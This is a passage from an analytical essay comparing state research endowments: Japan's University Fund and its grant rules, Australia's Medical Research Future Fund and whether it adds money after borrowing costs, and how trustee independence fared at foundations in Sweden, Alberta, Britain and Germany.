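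The government also wants JST to build a reserve of ¥600 billion, enough to pay the maximum grants for two years. Until the reserve is full, each year's grants should come to about a third of the existing reserve and the latest realised profit combined. The rest stays in the fund. The ministries involved meet to set the exact grant total.

For 2024–25, JST had a reserve of ¥68.1 billion and a realised profit of ¥116.7 billion from the year before. A third of these combined was about ¥62 billion, but the government approved only ¥32.1 billion. The next year the same calculation allowed about ¥136 billion, and the government approved ¥46.6 billion.

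The reserve rule is therefore not the reason grants have been low. The government had certified only one university by the end of 2024–25 and two by the end of 2025–26. JST (2024) reported the education ministry's assurance that there was enough money for all the grants planned for Tohoku University, the first to be certified.

Taniguchi estimates the limit for 2026–27 at ¥226 billion. Grants will come to about ¥66 billion if existing recipients get the same as in 2025–26 and Kyoto University, certified in July 2026, gets the expected ¥20 billion. That would leave slightly more than ¥600 billion in the reserve. The reserve would then be full, and the one-third rule would no longer apply.

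JST's grants in 2025–26 were 0.4 per cent of the fund's balance, whereas Australia's medical research fund pays out about 2.6 per cent of its balance. Taniguchi reasonably argues that Japan should support more universities and give larger grants, though JST must also prepare for higher interest and the repayments after 2041. But the debt can't fully explain the low payout, because the government's rule already sets money aside and would still have allowed almost three times as much in grants in 2025–26.

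### How a university qualifies

Parliament passed the law behind the selection scheme in May 2022. A university that wants to become a "University for International Research Excellence" applies to the education ministry with proposals for reform. A ministry panel of experts examines the proposals and may spend months refining them with the university. The minister then certifies the university. Before JST pays any money, the university must also get the government's approval for a detailed plan to strengthen its research. Support can last for up to 25 years.

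The conditions cover growth and governance as well as research. A university must aim to expand its activities by about 3 per cent a year, which would roughly double its budget over the 25 years. It also needs a governing body with outside members to decide its main plans and budget.

Parliament made such councils compulsory for several of the largest national universities, including Tohoku and Kyoto, when it amended the National University Corporation Act in 2023. Each university's president appoints the members with the education minister's approval.

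The scheme also leads universities to reorganise internally. Each proposes its own reforms, and those of the three universities certified so far differ considerably.

Tohoku, in the north-eastern city of Sendai, became the first candidate in 2023. The minister certified it in November 2024, and JST began paying its first grant, of ¥15.4 billion, in February 2025. The university plans to spend ¥30 billion over five years on hiring about 500 people, according to JST's *Government announces 100-billion-yen policy package for international brain circulation* (2025). Spread evenly, that would be ¥6 billion a year, or more than a third of Tohoku's 2025–26 grant.

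The Institute of Science Tokyo became the second university eligible for support from the fund on 23 January 2026. It had existed only since 2024, when Tokyo Institute of Technology merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University. The institute promised reforms to help its medical researchers and engineers work together, according to Jiji Press' *Science Tokyo Becomes 2nd Univ. Eligible for State Aid* (2026). Its first grant was ¥12.4 billion.

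Kyoto's approval took longer. The panel said in December 2025 that both Kyoto and Science Tokyo met the criteria, but it wanted to spend up to a year improving Kyoto's plan. The minister certified Kyoto on 31 July 2026, and Jiji Press' *Kyoto Univ. Becomes 3rd Eligible for State Aid* (2026) put the university's first-year grant at about ¥20 billion. Kyoto agreed to replace its traditional small, independent research units with larger, more open departments.

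A change like that affects everyone at the university. In a traditional Japanese unit, junior researchers usually work under one professor, who has great power over their careers. A department could give them more independence and make equipment easier to share, but it could also weaken small groups that have worked well for decades. Kyoto's researchers are better placed than the ministry to weigh these effects, but the university was negotiating with a panel that could delay its funding.

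The University of Tokyo was still under review at the end of July 2026, after a series of scandals. The ministry expects to certify only a few universities.

### Doctoral students and the 2025 exception

Since March 2025, JST has also supported doctoral students at universities across the country through a programme called SPRING. The government set aside about ¥20 billion a year of the fund's returns for them. The table shows all the grants it had approved by March 2026, in billions of yen. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

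| Recipient | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku University | 15.4 | 16.9 | 32.4 |
| Institute of Science Tokyo | – | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Doctoral students | 16.7 | 16.8 | 33.5 |
| Recruiting young researchers from overseas | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **32.1** | **46.6** | **78.7** |

Doctoral students have received 43 per cent of the money so far, slightly more than Tohoku University, so the fund has spread its benefits more widely than its reputation suggests. But the students' share fell from 52 per cent to 36 per cent in the second year, and it will keep falling as the ministry certifies more universities, unless the government raises the amount for students.

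The last line of the table comes from an exception the government made in 2025. The fund's rules had allowed it to support only certified universities and doctoral students. That June the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told ministers to find ways to attract researchers from abroad. The Trump administration had suspended subsidies to Harvard University and restricted foreign researchers, and the European Union and Canada were already offering money to scientists who might want to move.

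The government responded with the J-RISE Initiative, a package worth about ¥100 billion. It included a plan to change the fund's rules in August so that institutions outside the certified group could use several billion yen of returns to recruit young researchers. JST would invite applications and help pay for salaries and start-up costs. Funding would come from the ordinary budget starting the following year.

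The grants approved by March 2026 totaled only ¥0.4 billion. In JST's example, hiring a researcher on ¥30 million a year would cost the university about ¥100 million a year, including three junior researchers and laboratory start-up costs. At that rate, ¥0.4 billion would support four such researchers for a year.

The exception was a sensible use of idle money. The fund had far more than its recipients could use, and researchers who were thinking of leaving America in the summer of 2025 might not have waited for the next budget. But ministers were able to add a new purpose, and with it new beneficiaries, within months and apparently without new legislation. A less careful government could do the same for a cause that had little to do with research, and a reserve approaching ¥600 billion would make that tempting.

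### The objections

The most common objection is that the scheme gives too much money to too few universities. Some university officials argue that Japan would get more from spreading the money among individual researchers, as it already does through KAKENHI, a large competitive grant programme. JST's president, Kazuhito Hashimoto, agreed in the agency's 2023–24 report that this would be better if the aim were to produce more papers. But he wrote that the aim is to build universities that can rival the best in the world, and that for this "it is necessary to invest a large amount of funds in a concentrated manner."

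Hashimoto's answer makes the dispute partly about goals. The government justified the fund by pointing to the decline in Japan's research, including its fall from fourth to tenth place among countries for highly cited papers between the late 1990s and 2017–19. That ranking counts papers from the whole country. If many modest grants would improve it more than large grants to three universities, the fund is a poor remedy for that decline.

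There is still a case for concentrating the funding, because small grants cannot easily pay for some of the things that attract leading researchers, such as expensive shared equipment, competitive salaries and good administrative support. Japan also already has a programme for individual researchers, so the fund adds something different. But the case lacks evidence, since JST began paying the first university in February 2025, far too recently to know whether its research has improved.

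A second dispute concerns universities' freedom to govern themselves. Many academics opposed the 2023 law on governing councils because it gave the education minister a say over who sits on them. The ministry told parliament that the minister would not refuse a university president's nominees unless they were clearly unsuitable.

Critics had good reason to doubt this assurance. In 1983 the government told parliament that the prime minister's power to appoint members of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, was only a formality. But in 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars the council had nominated. A minister's promise to approve nominations is only a custom, like the Australian practice of leaving grant approval to officials.

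The growth target worries researchers whose work earns little money. A university can grow by signing contracts with companies, attracting donations and helping its staff to start businesses. Engineers and medical researchers can help with all of these, but mathematicians and historians usually can't. If a university's president has to show growth of 3 per cent every year, departments that bring in money will have a stronger claim on new posts.

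The target applies to the university as a whole, so a university can use income from one department to support another. Rich American universities do this, and their endowments help to pay for research that has no commercial value. Whether Japanese universities will do the same depends on their presidents and the new councils. The ministry could encourage it by judging universities on their spending on basic research as well as on their growth.

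### Influence over institutions

Japan's education minister has no say over individual research projects. If a chemist at Tohoku wants money for an experiment, the university decides whether to provide it. The scheme therefore has no real equivalent of Australia's Burnie grant.

A Japanese minister could still favour a university for political reasons, but this would be harder to hide than in Australia. By the end of July 2026 the minister had certified only three universities, each after a panel had examined its case, and the press followed the process closely. Few people outside medical research would have noticed most of the Australian health department's calls for applications. A bad decision would matter much more in Japan, however, because it could commit the fund to one university for 25 years.

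Japan's minister influences universities mainly through the conditions attached to the money. The Australian minister can shape what a laboratory studies by choosing the topic of a funding call, whereas Japan's conditions can change who governs a university, how it organises its departments and which kinds of work it needs to grow. They also affect researchers who receive nothing from the fund.

Universities may change before anyone tells them to. A president who hopes for ¥10 billion or more a year has a strong incentive to propose reforms the panel is likely to approve, and to avoid nominating council members the minister might dislike. An auditor who looked only for grants made against expert advice would miss this influence, because the university would have volunteered the changes and the experts would have approved them.

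## Does an endowment add money to research when the state is in debt?

Japan's University Fund lists its government loans in its accounts. Australia's Medical Research Future Fund has no loans, but the government that funded it is heavily in debt. In January, Burshtein (2026) wrote in *Labor 'vision' blind to harsh reality of debt/deficit disaster* that the national debt was about to pass A$1 trillion. The government could have used the fund's A$20 billion to borrow less. For taxpayers, the fund therefore adds only what it earns above the interest on that debt, and it takes market risk to earn it.

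Critics noted before the fund existed that a government in deficit would have to borrow the money to put into it. Murphy and Brett (2015) quoted one of them in *Medical Research Future Fund Bill 2015*, a briefing for members of parliament. The finance minister, Mathias Cormann, had argued that the fund would cut net debt, according to Quadrant's *Abbott's medical waste* (2014). But in Treasury's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2014), an official told senators that the effect would be broadly neutral, because the government could have paid down debt with the same cash. The official was right, since the health savings behind the fund reduced net debt and would have done so whether the government invested the money or repaid bonds with it.

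### What A$20 billion gains or loses

The fund returned 5.3 per cent a year from September 2015 to December 2025. Over the same period its benchmark, the cash rate plus 1.5 percentage points, averaged 3.5 per cent, so the cash rate averaged about 2 per cent. If the government had borrowed A$20 billion at that rate and invested it in the fund, it would have earned A$1,060 million a year and paid A$400 million in interest, for an annual gain of A$660 million.

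The cash rate is only a rough guide to the cost of borrowing, because governments mostly sell longer-term bonds, which usually pay higher interest. The second line of the table therefore adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

| Case | Return (%) | Interest rate (%) | Yearly gain or loss on A$20 billion (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to December 2025, at the cash rate | 5.3 | 2.0 | 660 |
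| The same, one point above the cash rate | 5.3 | 3.0 | 460 |
| July 2020 to June 2025, at the cash rate | 6.5 | 2.3 | 840 |
| Past average return, June 2026 cash rate | 5.3 | 4.35 | 190 |
| A bad decade | 2.35 | 4.35 | −400 |

The third line covers the first five years after the fund reached its full size. The government withdrew an average of A$585 million a year for grants over that period, and the extra return was larger than that even with a percentage point added to the interest rate. But about half of the five-year gain came in 2020–21, when markets were recovering from the start of the pandemic.

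In the bad decade, the fund earns 2.35 per cent a year, its average in its four weakest full years. The government pays 4.35 per cent on its debt, the cash rate in June 2026 according to the South Australian Public Trustee's *Quarterly Investment Report* (2026). If the fund paid out A$650 million a year in grants, it would end the decade with about A$18 billion. The government would be A$4.7 billion worse off than if it had repaid A$20 billion of debt at the start and borrowed each year to pay for the same grants.

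The fourth line is probably too pessimistic, because returns tend to rise with interest rates. The fund earned 8.4 and 9 per cent in the two financial years to June 2025, when the cash rate was about 4.3 per cent. A fairer forecast uses the Future Fund Board's target, which moves with the cash rate. If the Board achieves the midpoint of that target, the fund earns 1.75 percentage points above the cash rate, or A$350 million a year on A$20 billion. Today's grants of A$650 million are almost twice that, and the A$1 billion planned for 2030–31 is almost three times. The government could pay for the rest of the grants without a fund, by repaying debt and spending the interest it saved.

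Even the A$350 million is partly a reward for taking risk. In *A Future Without Future Funds*, Burshtein (2023) calls Australia's newer investment funds leveraged, because the government in effect borrows to invest and hopes to earn more than the interest. He calculated that the original Future Fund lost about A$6 billion in economic terms in the year to March 2023, because it returned 1.1 per cent and he assumed a borrowing cost of 4.1 per cent. He probably overstated the loss, since 4.1 per cent was the cash rate when he was writing in August 2023, and the rate was lower throughout the year he measured. He wants the government to sell all the funds' investments and pay down debt.

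One poor year is weak evidence against funds with such long horizons, and Burshtein acknowledges that the original fund had returned an average of 7.7 per cent a year since 2006. But he is right about the risk. A fund that beats its borrowing cost on average can still lose money in a recession, because investments often lose value when tax revenue is falling and the government has to borrow more.

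New South Wales considered a similar plan in 2021. State officials reportedly recommended borrowing A$20 billion to invest in shares and other assets, and Burshtein cites a warning from the rating agency S&P that this would weaken the state's credit profile. The head of the state's parliamentary budget office called the plan "very risky". The plan would probably have made money, since interest rates were close to zero when the officials proposed it and the medical research fund returned 5.4 per cent a year over the four years from July 2021. The officials couldn't have known that it would. A state that borrowed the same sum in 2026 would start with much higher interest costs.

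Australian budget rules make these funds attractive to governments because buying financial assets doesn't count towards the underlying cash balance, the measure of surplus or deficit that gets most attention. Interest on the money borrowed to buy them does count, and Tunny (2024) argues that income from off-budget investments often fails to cover it. The medical research fund's income has covered it so far. Even so, a minister can announce a A$20 billion fund without adding A$20 billion to the reported deficit, while the interest appears year by year in another part of the budget. Firstlinks, an investment newsletter, makes the same criticism of Australia's A$10 billion housing fund.

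### The finance department's tests

The Australian Department of Finance presumes that the government should allocate public money through the ordinary budget. It therefore applies three tests to a fund. There must be a clear need to reserve money outside the budget, and a clear need to hold financial assets. The fund's management must also be the most efficient available, given how long the money will stay invested, how quickly the fund may need cash and how much risk it can take.

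The Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury applied these tests to the medical research fund in their 2024 review. They justified reserving the money on the grounds that it gives researchers certainty. On management, they cited the Board's record and the savings from pooling investments. Four smaller government funds place some of their capital with the medical research fund and receive a return linked to its riskier assets. The Board therefore does not have to build a separate portfolio for each, but closing the medical research fund would raise costs for the other four.

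The review is weakest on the need to hold financial assets. The Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury wrote that returns had on average exceeded the cost of borrowing, and cited A$6.4 billion of earnings up to September 2024. That figure is net of investment fees but not of interest. Interest on the government's contributions would have been roughly A$2.1 billion by then at the cash rate, or about A$3.4 billion, over half the earnings, at a rate one percentage point higher. The fund still made a profit after interest, but much less than A$6.4 billion. A profit also doesn't establish a need to hold financial assets, since the same argument would justify borrowing to invest for any purpose.

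Japan makes the cost of borrowing easier to see because the Japan Science and Technology Agency pays interest on its loans out of the University Fund's earnings, and only the remainder is available for grants. If Australia's fund had to pay interest at the June 2026 cash rate, it would owe A$870 million a year. The drawback of Japan's arrangement is that the agency invests more cautiously to be sure of repaying the loans. Australia could show the cost without changing its investments by publishing the estimated interest beside the fund's earnings each year.

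### Where the capital came from

Apart from the A$1 billion left in the closed Health and Hospitals Fund, almost all of the Australian fund's capital came from savings in the health budget. In its budget document *Medical Research Future Fund* (2014), the Australian Government promised to reinvest "every dollar of estimated savings" from that year's health reforms until the fund reached A$20 billion. *$20 billion Medical Research Future Fund*, a fact sheet from the doctors' association AMA Victoria, lists the planned sources of savings, including changes to Medicare rebates, patients' payments for medicines, thresholds for private insurance and payments to the states.

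Researchers therefore gained a fund largely at the expense of patients, doctors and state hospitals. The fund at least kept the money in health if the government would have made the cuts anyway, but if the promise of medical research made the cuts easier to defend, the fund did some harm to health care before it paid for any research. 2LT's *The Medical Research Future Fund has grown far beyond its target* (2025), a republished article, calls the fund the "sweetener" in a harsh budget. The budget also proposed a A$7 charge for seeing a family doctor, which the government abandoned after a public outcry. New Matilda (2015) reported that the dispute had also delayed the fund.

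The capital was only loosely linked to particular savings. In late 2015 the ministers credited A$2.11 billion of "realised savings" and A$29.5 million left over from the closed fund, according to the Australian Government's *Medical Research Future Fund (Crediting of Amounts) Determination 2015 (No. 1)* (2015). The last credit, of A$3.2 billion, represented the *estimated* value of savings, as published six years earlier and adjusted for later decisions. The Australian Government's *Medical Research Future Fund (Crediting of Amounts) Determination 2020* (2020) also records that the ministers consulted the government's debt office about the transfer date, which was July 2020, when the government was borrowing heavily to get through the pandemic. The savings justified the payment, but because the government was in deficit, in practice it had to borrow the money.

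### Did the older funder lose out?

The Australian Government promised in 2014 that the fund's money would come "in addition to existing funding profiles". A government can break such a promise without cutting anything, by letting the budget of the older funder, the NHMRC, fall behind inflation while the new fund grows.

According to the 2024 review by the Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury, total federal funding for medical research rose from A$950 million in 2016–17 to A$1.6 billion in 2021–22. Most of the funding that did not come from the fund's grants was NHMRC money. Consumer prices rose by about 11 per cent between the two years, so the table shows the amounts for both years in 2021–22 prices.

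| A$ million, in 2021–22 prices | 2016–17 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Research Future Fund grants | 68 | 628 |
| NHMRC and other federal programmes | 990 | 970 |
| Total | 1,060 | 1,600 |

The fund accounts for the whole increase. Other funding fell slightly, but that fall may only reflect rounding in the published totals.

NHMRC funding has probably fallen in real terms since then. Its awards averaged A$887 million a year over the past decade and hardly grew, according to 2LT. The 2014 budget chart showed NHMRC funding rising by 2.5 per cent a year from 2018–19, as an illustrative assumption. If funding in 2018–19 was close to A$887 million, it would have reached about A$1.08 billion by 2026–27 at that rate. Keeping up with inflation would have taken about A$1.14 billion by June 2026. In its letter to the Australian Society for Medical Research, the Australian Government (2026) put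 the NHMRC's grant account at "around $1 billion" a year.

That leaves a gap of very roughly A$80 million to A$140 million a year, between an eighth and a fifth of the medical research fund's A$650 million. Even if the fund caused the whole gap, most of its grants would still be extra money for research.

After the May 2026 Budget, the lobby group Research Australia complained in *Federal budget health and medical research and innovation gets budget lift* that NHMRC funding was still growing more slowly than forecast inflation, after "years of real decline". According to Lab Online's *Does the 2025–26 Budget do enough for science?*, the government had set the NHMRC's account for 2025–26 below its own previous forecast a year earlier. The Australian Society for Medical Research asked for an immediate 20 per cent increase. It pointed out that the NHMRC had rejected 91.9 per cent of applications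 in the 2025 round of its Ideas grants, and that 68 per cent of the applications judged internationally excellent went unfunded.

Those figures show a shortage of money but give little evidence of its cause. In 2015, before the medical research fund had made any grants, researchers were already complaining that funding had stagnated in real terms since 2011 and that NHMRC success rates had fallen from 24 per cent to under 15 per cent by 2014, as New Matilda reported. Success rates also depend on how many people apply and how much each winner receives. An evaluation by the NHMRC (2026) found that its grant account had grown in real terms over three decades, but the average grant had also grown and success rates had dropped.

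### What the 2024 review left unanswered

The fund's Act required the 2024 review to consider whether the fund had "complemented and enhanced" other federal support for medical research, and whether it had otherwise affected the total amount of that support. The Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury answered yes to the first question. They reasoned that the NHMRC mostly backs researchers' own ideas, while the fund chooses topics and helps to turn results into treatments. Researchers and patient groups they heard from valued having both kinds of funding.

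None of the review's seven findings answers the second question. The departments showed that total funding had risen, but their total included the fund itself. The finding that the two programmes complement each other doesn't settle whether money moved between them, because they can do different jobs well even if one grows at the other's expense.

To tell whether the Medical Research Future Fund added money to research, an analyst would have to estimate what the NHMRC would have received without it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Science, Research and Innovation (SRI) Budget Tables* (2024) cover federal research spending from 1978 to 2025, so the analyst could compare the NHMRC's funding trend before 2014 with its trend as the fund's payouts grew. Comparing the NHMRC with research programmes that had no such fund would help to separate the fund's effect from that of general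 austerity. If growth in NHMRC funding slowed after 2015 while similar programmes kept growing, that would suggest the fund's payouts replaced money the NHMRC would otherwise have received.

The comparison would be difficult because the 2014 budget also cut the Australian Research Council and the national science agency. The NHMRC could have done better than both and still lost money because of the fund. Records of budget decisions would be more direct evidence, especially any advice to ministers that the NHMRC didn't need an increase because the new fund was growing. Without such evidence, modest substitution seems likely but unproven. The A$140 million gap isn't a firm upper limit on substitution, since a government without the fund might have raised NHMRC funding faster than inflation.

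Keeping the two funders' accounts separate at least makes it possible to ask whether the endowment adds money to research. According to Murphy and Brett, the government first planned to send most of the fund's earnings to the NHMRC, and Labor tried to amend the 2015 bill to route the grants through the NHMRC's account. This would have put experts in charge of the money, but a treasurer could then have cut the NHMRC's ordinary funding and let the endowment fill the gap. In the 2024 review, the Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury suggested a similar option, in which the fund's surplus returns in good years could pay for part of the NHMRC's grants and reduce government borrowing. The NHMRC (2026) is already working with the health department to align the two programmes, and the government should keep publishing how much of the money comes from each source.

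### The costs that grants leave behind

A grant usually pays for a project's researchers, equipment and materials. The university or institute that hosts the project also needs buildings, electricity, computer systems, accountants and ethics committees. The Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes estimates that these indirect costs come to at least 63 cents for every dollar spent on research, and the Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury cite this estimate. The association has an interest in a high figure because its members would benefit if the government covered these costs.

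On that estimate, hosts must find another A$410 million each year to support A$650 million of grants. If the fund's A$650 million had to cover those extra costs too, it would support only about A$400 million of grants. The hosts draw the extra money from donations, fees, other government support or their reserves, and some of it would otherwise have paid for their own research. An institute with little spare money may have to turn down a grant it has won.

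Murphy and Brett recorded that groups commenting on the 2015 bill had already asked for help with indirect costs. The extra payouts that Butler announced for the four years from 2026–27 include A$128 million for these costs. If the rest of the fund's money in those years goes to research grants, the indirect costs will come to almost A$1.9 billion, of which the new support will cover about 7 per cent.

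## Have independent trustees kept politicians out of other state-endowed foundations?

Independent trustees have only partly kept politicians out. Germany, Sweden, Britain and the Canadian province of Alberta each gave public capital to foundations and put trustees in charge of the grants, whereas in Australia the health minister chooses the topics. Later governments abolished the Alberta foundation and Britain's Nesta, and a Swedish government took control of every seat on its foundations' boards. The German foundation has kept its structure, but a serving minister became its chairman in 2024.

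None of these governments appears to have spent the capital on an unrelated purpose, but the governments of Sweden and Alberta wanted a say over the grants.

| | Volkswagen Foundation | Alberta foundation | Swedish foundations | Nesta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1962 | 1980 | 1993–94 | 1998 |
| Who owns the capital | The foundation | The province | The foundations | A public body until 2012, then a charitable trust |
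| Who appoints the trustees | Two governments, seven each | The provincial cabinet, partly from other bodies' nominees | At first mostly the boards, then the government, then mostly the boards again | Ministers until 2012, then the charity |
| Who chooses the grants | Its managers, with board approval for major decisions | The trustees, advised by scientists | The boards, advised by outside experts | Nesta |
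| What a later government changed | No takeover | Abolished the trustees and kept the capital | Took all the board seats, then proposed returning most of them | Abolished the public body and gave the capital to the trust |

### Sweden rewrites the charters

A Swedish government designed its research foundations to withstand political interference from the next government. Their money came from the wage-earner funds, which began as a trade-union plan to move company shares into collective ownership. The plan divided Swedish politics for years, even after parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983. A centre-right majority abolished the funds in 1991 and put most of the money into research.

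Eklund (2019) writes in *Stiftelserna ett kvartssekel* that an important reason for choosing independent foundations was to stop the Social Democrats from reversing the decision after an election. Klas Eklund, an economist who had sat on the board of one of the foundations, wrote this history at their request and admits that he could hardly be less impartial.

The Swedish Government's *Ökad frihet för vissa stiftelser som finansierar forskning* (2010), a bill to give research foundations more freedom, sets out their original rules. The government created two foundations in December 1993 and five more in June 1994. It appointed the first boards, but each board was then to choose all but one of its successors, with the government appointing the other. The largest, the Foundation for Strategic Research (SSF), received 6 billion kronor for science, engineering and medicine. Mistra received 2.5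 billion for environmental research.

The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 and asked the foundations to apply for changes to the rules on their boards. Läkartidningen (1996), a Swedish medical journal, reported that none of them would. The foundations also refused to reserve money for work that state research agencies supported, saying their charters didn't allow it. Up to then, they had resisted the new government as their founders had hoped.

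The education minister, Carl Tham, then proposed amending the law to let the government rewrite the charters of state-created foundations without their boards' consent. The government argued that it was undemocratic for boards to choose their own successors. It also had plans for the money, including doctoral training and permanent research funding at smaller colleges. It expected that coordinating the foundations' grants with its own would free up money in the state budget.

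In a parliamentary debate that November (Riksdag, 1996), the Centre Party argued that the government should appoint only a third of each board. Parliament approved the government's plan instead, and ministers gained the power to appoint and dismiss every member. Eklund recalls that the government gained only some of the seats and couldn't change the charters, but the 2010 bill is the better source because it cites the law and the parliamentary decisions.

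The new law did not let the government change a foundation's purpose, so Mistra's money had to go to environmental research, whoever sat on its board. But a government could still pass some of its own costs on to a foundation. According to Eklund, the finance ministry made STINT, which supports universities' international work, pay part of the cost of an EU research programme, despite the education ministry's objection. That left STINT with less for its own grants.

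In March 2010 a centre-right government proposed giving back control of most of the board seats. At SSF, for example, it would appoint two of the ten members and the outgoing board would appoint the other eight. The heads of four state research agencies would propose two of those eight, the universities two and the scientific academies three, and the board would choose the last one itself. In 2019 Eklund described the foundations as almost beyond politicians' reach, which suggests the change went through.

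Even then, ministers would have some indirect influence. Stockholm University questioned whether the state research agencies' nominees would strengthen researchers' voice, because the government appoints the agencies' heads. SSF itself wanted the government to keep choosing its chair, according to its reply to an earlier draft, *Remissvar på promemorian Utseende av styrelseledamöter i forskningsstiftelser som bildats med löntagarfondsmedel*.

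The bill also left the government's power over the charters in place, stating only that ministers should use it with restraint. The government asked for parliament's approval because parliament had endorsed the earlier takeover. The law on foundations did not require that approval, so a future government could take the seats again without passing a new law.

The capital has lasted longer than planned. The five largest foundations started with 14.4 billion kronor, which the founders expected to last about 15 years. By spring 2019 they had paid out 33.4 billion and still held 30.6 billion, or a little over US$3 billion. Eklund attributes this to one of the strongest stock market rises in history. His figures are not adjusted for inflation, and STINT ended the period with less than it had received.

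### Alberta's trustees never owned the money

Alberta's government founded its medical research foundation with C$300 million. The founding bill, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research Act* (1979), gave the trustees broad power over spending. The provincial treasurer held and invested the capital, but had to pay the trustees whatever they thought the foundation needed. The only limit was that a payment could not take the endowment below the amount the province had put in. The treasurer had to value the assets at cost, so a paper loss wouldn't stop the grants.

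The cabinet appointed nine trustees for terms of up to five years. Two universities, the doctors' professional college and a medical research charity each nominated one, and the cabinet chose the other five freely. From 1985, the trustees were to elect their own chairman and nominate one of those five, leaving the cabinet free to choose only four. At least 11 scientists advised on grant applications, and an international panel was to review the foundation every six years.

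The Legislative Assembly of Alberta (1994) heard that the government had kept the foundation at arm's length to protect it from "the hills and valleys of ever-changing politics". The arrangement also attracted more money. Research Money's *Alberta increases support of health research with $500-M boost to AHFMR endowment* reports that, soon after an international panel published its review, the province promised the extra $500 million over three years from 2005–06.

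Five years later, the trustees were gone. The same party had governed Alberta throughout, so the threat wasn't an incoming opposition. A new research law took effect on 1 January 2010 and reorganised ten provincially funded bodies into four corporations, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Alta. ag research moved to new “innovation” agency* (2010). The medical foundation became one of the four, Alberta Innovates – Health Solutions, that day, according to the University of Alberta's *Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research (AHFMR)*.

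The *Alberta Research and Innovation Act* (2009) kept the endowment funds going. The government's own treasurer already held the capital, so the government didn't have to seize any.

The closure alarmed researchers at the University of Calgary. The foundation had been paying about C$75 million a year in grants and salaries, and some 250 researchers and physicians could lose their positions, according to Global News' *Loss of medical research fund ‘potentially catastrophic’*. In a letter, three professors wrote that the province had withdrawn the money because the research did not "create wealth". Jacques Magnan, who ran the new agency, replied that it would still spend up to C$75 million a year on medical research and still use peer review. But its grants would be shorter, and it would no longer pay doctors full-time salaries.

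In *The evolving relationship between science and society*, Magnan defended the change by arguing that research can't operate in isolation from society. An elected government may reasonably want a different kind of research after 30 years. The government could have argued for that through the six-yearly reviews. But the trustees could have refused, and since 1985 they had been hard to replace with loyalists, so it was probably easier to abolish them than to persuade them.

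In 2016 the province also cut its yearly draw on the endowment by almost a third, from C$69 million to C$47 million, as part of wider budget cuts, according to Research Money's *Opposition growing to Alberta health research cuts*. Under the 1979 rules, the trustees would have decided how much to request, and the treasurer would have had to pay it. The endowment still existed, but its payout had become part of the province's ordinary budget. That May the province also announced that it would merge the four corporations under a single board to save about C$2 million a year (Fredericks 2016, *Alberta Innovates to be consolidated*).

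### Britain gives Nesta its money

Britain's parliament created the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (NESTA) in the *National Lottery Act 1998*. Its job was to support talented people, help inventors turn ideas into products and improve public knowledge of science and the arts. A minister could change how it pursued these aims only if NESTA asked and both houses of parliament agreed. But it was still a public body, and ministers appointed its trustees.

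In its last report as a public body, NESTA (2012) said its endowment began with £250 million of National Lottery money and received another £75 million in 2006. Parliament also approved £95 million in 2003, according to BAILII's *National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (Increase of Endowment) Order* (2003). NESTA's summary doesn't list this sum, so the total it received is uncertain. In March 2012 the endowment was worth £321 million, slightly less than the £325 million in NESTA's summary and well below it after inflation.

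The government announced in October 2010 that NESTA would leave the public sector as part of its reform of public bodies. Baroness Wilcox, a business minister, told the House of Lords that NESTA's future was secure and that its work should not suffer, according to Hansard (2012). The public body ceased to exist on 1 April 2012. Its endowment went to a charitable trust, and a new charity called Nesta became the trust's only trustee.

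The trust also has a Protector to check that its administration and procedures are proper. *Nesta becomes an independent charity* (2012), a government announcement, named James Sinclair Taylor as the first. The government appoints the Protector, according to LittleSis' *NESTA Trust and NESTA have/had a generic relationship*, a page in a volunteer-edited database. If so, the government can still choose who watches over the trust, though it has no say in the trust's grants.

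Nesta became more independent in 2012 because ministers wanted fewer public bodies, not because its trustees had fought off an attack. The 1998 Act had not protected it from abolition, and ministers controlled it and were free to reorganise it. Alberta's government had used the same kind of freedom two years earlier to bring its foundation's work under closer control. Nesta is better protected now because a future government would have to take money from a charity.

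### Two governments share a board

The West German government and the state of Lower Saxony agreed to turn the carmaker Volkswagen into a public company, sell 60 per cent of the shares and use the proceeds for a research foundation, now the Volkswagen Foundation. Each government kept a fifth of the company, as zukunft.niedersachsen's *History & Financing* explains. The Volkswagen Foundation's *About us* dates the founding to 1962 and gives the starting capital as 1 billion Deutschmarks, or just over €500 million. The foundation aims to preserve the capital's real value, and by June 2025 the capital had grown to €4.1 billion (Volkswagen Foundation, 2025).

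The foundation owns this capital under civil law. Under its current statutes, adopted in March 2025, the federal government and Lower Saxony each choose seven of the supervisory board's 14 members for five-year terms (Volkswagen Foundation, 2025). Members may not take instructions, and most can serve only two terms. The board appoints the managers and must approve the main funding priorities and any grant of fundamental importance.

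Most board decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, so if all 14 members vote, one government's seven appointees need at least three of the other's. Changing the statutes takes ten votes, however many members attend. Lower Saxony chooses the chair and the federal government chooses the first deputy, and either officer can veto such a change. Even the full board can't alter the essence of the foundation's purpose. If the foundation closes, the two governments split the assets but must spend them on that same purpose, so neither can gain general revenue by closing it.

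These rules don't keep politicians off the board. In September 2024 Lower Saxony's science minister, Falko Mohrs, became its chairman, and a member of Volkswagen's management board joined at the same time, according to the Volkswagen Foundation (2024). The two governments also choose the chair and first deputy, and can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason.

The dividends on Lower Saxony's remaining Volkswagen shares, and a tenth of the foundation's other available income, go to research in the state. The state's science ministry recommends how to spend this money, and the foundation's board makes the final decision. Mohrs became chairman of the board that decides on his own ministry's proposals.

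That is an obvious conflict of interest, but the statutes limit how much money it affects. The ministry's reserved share is only a tenth of the foundation's investment income, and the minister can't win a vote without support from the federal government's appointees. The reserved share also gives Lower Saxony a good reason not to interfere with the foundation.

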